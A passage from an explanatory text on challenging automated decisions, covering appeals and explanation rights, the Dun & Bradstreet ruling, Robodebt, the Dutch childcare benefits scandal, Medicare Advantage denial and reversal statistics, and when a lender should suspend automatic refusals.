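Even a reviewer with plenty of time will miss errors that only the applicant could recognise, such as the missing card limit in the lending example. An appeal can correct them afterwards.

Appeals come late, though. If the applicant needed the loan to buy a van for a job starting on Monday, a reversal three weeks later comes too late for the job. An agency can refund a debt it wrongly collected, but the person may already have missed the rent to pay it. In the United States, insurers' initial refusals to cover care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation.

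Review before the decision can prevent such losses, but the officer works from the file, which was wrong here. An organisation can combine the two by sending people a proposed decision with its reasons and giving them time to reply before it takes effect. This slows the decision and only helps people who can reply.

### What a person must be told

The main European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the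 city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK went back to court.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that someone in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the bureau's real assessment differed from the score it sent her, it must explain the difference. The explanation must also be clear enough for her to contest the decision, so a formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough.

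The judges suggested it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The example lender might write: "We treated your card as fully used because its limit was missing. With a limit of 5,000, you would have scored 216, and we would have approved the loan." But a true statement of this kind can still be useless to the applicant. If two more years at the same address would also have lifted the score above 210, the lender could mention only that and not the card. Applicants therefore also need to see their data, which the GDPR lets them request separately.

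A company can no longer refuse to explain a score just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. But weighing each case separately takes time, and CK had waited more than five years since her first court victory. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

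The right to this explanation is clearest for solely automated decisions. An applicant an officer refused at 200 might therefore have a weaker claim to one than an applicant the algorithm refused at 150. The lender should give both the same explanation, because the same wrong data could have affected either.

### Notice before use and after use

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so when it collects their data, before any decision is made. It must also explain roughly how the decisions work and what the consequences may be. A loan applicant who gets this notice can check their credit report, send a card statement with the application or try another lender. In California, people can sometimes opt out of the automated decision.

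Applicants need to know why they were refused to contest the decision, and a lender can give those reasons only in a notice sent after the algorithm has been used. Someone who urgently needs a loan may also not read a notice given beforehand. The lender should send the reasons without waiting for a request. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for access to data, so if applicants had only 14 days to appeal after a refusal, some would have to do so before they knew the reasons for it.

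### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme contacted people before demanding money. It began as a pilot in 2015 and looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they could not.

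For example, suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The system would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year and count A$13,000 as undeclared income during the months on benefits. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the later inquiry, points out that steady earnings are unlikely for students and others without standard full-time work. The department looked for debts as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

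The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or about 7,500 people a month, according to *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (Mortgage Business). Staff who checked a notice properly despite their volume targets could correct the recipient's figures but not the averaging rule.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), tribunal member Terry Carney repeatedly ruled that the debts were unenforceable and that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt. The department never appealed against such rulings. An appeal would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By accepting each defeat, the department avoided publicity and carried on averaging.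 The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

An outside investigation also failed. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with its rollout. That April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. Legal advice from 2014 had warned that averaging might not comply with social security law. The commission also found that a second official had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for ministers. It considered both cases serious corrupt conduct but lacked the admissible evidence for a prosecution, and it cleared four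 other people.

The scheme ended after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Class actions have brought the government's costs to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

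### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an advance towards childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. Parents have to pay part of the bill themselves. For years, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit from a parent who could not document paying their full share. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid the last €300 of their share might have to repay all of it.

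From 2013 the authority used a risk model to select applications for officials to check by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that the officials were not told why the model had flagged a file, so they could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud, and each parent then had to prove their own claim was valid. It labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of an ordinary repayment plan. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

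Parents could object and go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman called for compensation for more than 200 families in one group, and a lawyer inside the tax authority also advised paying compensation, but her managers did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority had done parents an unprecedented injustice, and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data-protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

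### How the risk built up

Both systems involved many people, but most of them handled individual cases. In Australia, an official could accept a payslip and a tribunal member could cancel a debt, while in the Netherlands an official could examine a flagged file. None of them had both the job of checking whether the rule was right and the power to change it. Those who could change it received incomplete information or ignored warnings.

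The burden of proof made this worse. When a person has to disprove the system's inference, failing to answer a letter leaves them with a debt, even though nobody has found any evidence of one. An official can then follow the rules correctly and still demand money the person does not owe.

Better explanations alone would not have prevented either scandal. Robodebt used arithmetic simple enough to explain in a sentence, and critics did point out the flaw. The Dutch risk model was harder to understand, but much of the damage came from the repayment rule that officials applied after the model selected a file.

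Robodebt's central rule was unlawful from the start, whereas the Dutch courts accepted the repayment rule for years. A lawyer's approval is therefore necessary, but it does not show that a system is safe to run. Someone also has to check what happens to the people it affects.

### Designing an appeal

An organisation first has to decide who hears appeals. If an applicant's card limit is missing from the data, the lender can add it and run the same model again, and people regard that as a fairer procedure than having no appeal. But an applicant who thinks the model is wrong about gig workers needs someone who can question the model, which a second officer who has to apply the same cut-off can't do. An outside body is more independent, though it may take longer and know less about the product.

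The appeal process should also let people get help from others. In interviews for *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties. A lender that accepts only an online form from the applicant shuts out a debt adviser who might have spotted an error.

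The second choice is whether the decision takes effect during the appeal. A lender can hardly pay out a disputed loan in that time, but it can keep the offered interest rate open. A debt or a dismissal is easier to suspend. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff neither start nor continue debt recovery during a dispute, unless a law expressly allows it.

That rule also has to be built into the software. An adviser told an Australian inquiry, in evidence quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), that a client with a brain injury kept getting calls demanding repayment while her case was under review, even though her record showed that recovery was on hold. Staff said the computer was making the calls and they could not override it.

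Time limits should apply to both sides. The applicant's time to appeal should start when the reasons arrive, and the organisation should have a deadline for its answer, with a shorter one for urgent cases. Otherwise a lender can defeat an appeal by waiting until the applicant no longer needs the loan.

Finally, a successful appeal should lead to a search for similar cases. In the earlier example, missing card limits caused 500 wrong refusals a month. If one in 50 of those applicants appealed and won, ten people would get their loans and 490 would not. The lender could find most of the 490 by searching the files of refused applicants for a blank card limit. Similarly, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and wanted rulings that affect policy to be published.

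### Why few appeals prove little

Suppose 100 of the 2,800 applicants whom the lender refuses automatically each month appeal, and 60 of them win. Those 60 are only about 2% of all refusals, but more refusals may have been wrong, because the other 2,700 applicants may not have known that they could appeal, may have gone to another lender, or may have assumed that an appeal was hopeless.

The lender can estimate how many wrong refusals went unappealed by rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 16 out of 200 were wrong, the best estimate for all 2,700 is 216 (with a 95% range of roughly 135 to 340). The appeals would then have corrected 60 out of about 276 errors, or 22%. The 60% reversal rate among appeals is also a poor guide to the error rate among all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

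The difference can be large in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are government-funded private insurance, mainly for people aged 65 or over. They often require the insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorization. In 2024 the insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

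HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, had experts examine a random sample of 250 denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that year, so the reversal rate on appeal is much higher than the error rate for all denials. If the error rate was still 13% in 2024, insurers denied about 530,000 requests that met the rules.

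Software helped make some of the decisions behind these figures, but insurers do not have to report those decisions separately. The figures therefore describe whole decision systems, not the accuracy of any algorithm.

### The dispute over nursing care

In June 2026 the inspector general published figures on care after a hospital stay, based on requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all denials that were reversed.

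| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed, out of all denials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes from the 95% reversal rate on appeal that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care. It also raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed and calls on the government to fix the initial reviews. Insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing requests for people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. At UnitedHealth, one of the largest insurers, 99.7% of appealed nursing denials were reversed, according to Becker's Payer Issues'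 *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

In response, an advocacy group for the health plans told MedCity News (*OIG*, 2026) that the data are old and that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations. AHIP, the insurers' trade body, argues that missing documents, out-of-network providers and excluded services can also explain denials (Becker's Payer Issues, *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*). If a doctor sends a missing document with the appeal, a reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong on the information available at the time.

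KFF adds another possible explanation. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals.

Newer figures weaken the objection that the data are old. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers still reversed 67% of appealed standard denials in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The drop from 80.7% may not reflect an improvement, because the newer figure covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests. It also covers all kinds of care, so it doesn't show what has happened in nursing care since 2024.

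A 95% reversal rate points to a fault in the first stage on any of these explanations, although the insurers are right that a reversal rate is not an error rate. If documents are missing, the insurer should ask for them before refusing. If it reverses refusals to avoid outside review, patients who do not appeal lose care because of refusals the insurer was unwilling to defend.

### When to suspend the system

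The lender does not need to suspend its algorithm because of one missing card limit, or even 500, if it can find and correct the affected files. It should suspend automatic refusals if it cannot tell which files are wrong, for example if a card company sent false limits that looked normal.

A fault in the rule itself is a stronger reason to stop. One reasoned ruling that a rule has no legal basis can apply to every case, however few people have appealed. An organisation that disagrees with the ruling should challenge it openly and stop taking money or jobs from people under the rule until it has an answer. The Australian department instead paid off the people who won their appeals and continued as before.

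Other signs come from the organisation's own records. The lender could decide in advance to suspend automatic refusals if more than 5% of a random sample prove wrong. The 16 out of 200, or 8%, would trigger that suspension. It should also suspend them if the reasons it sends to applicants do not match how the model produced their scores, because neither applicants nor officers can use those reasons to find errors. An agency whose staff cannot halt a wrongful demand for payment should stop sending demands until they can. An organisation should need less evidence to stop when the harm is more serious and lasting.

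During a suspension, the lender could keep approving people above the cut-off and send the 2,800 automatic refusals to officers. That would cost 840,000 a month, and its five reviewers would have 11 minutes per file instead of 35. The lender needs a plan for extra staff or slower decisions, and a named manager with the authority to use it. Without such a plan, the cost of stopping gives the lender a reason to keep refusing people by a method it no longer trusts.

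Before the lender turns automatic refusals back on, someone outside the team that runs them should examine the original files and confirm that the fault is gone. Robodebt resumed in 2017 with its averaging rule intact, after an investigation that relied on misleading information from the officials responsible.
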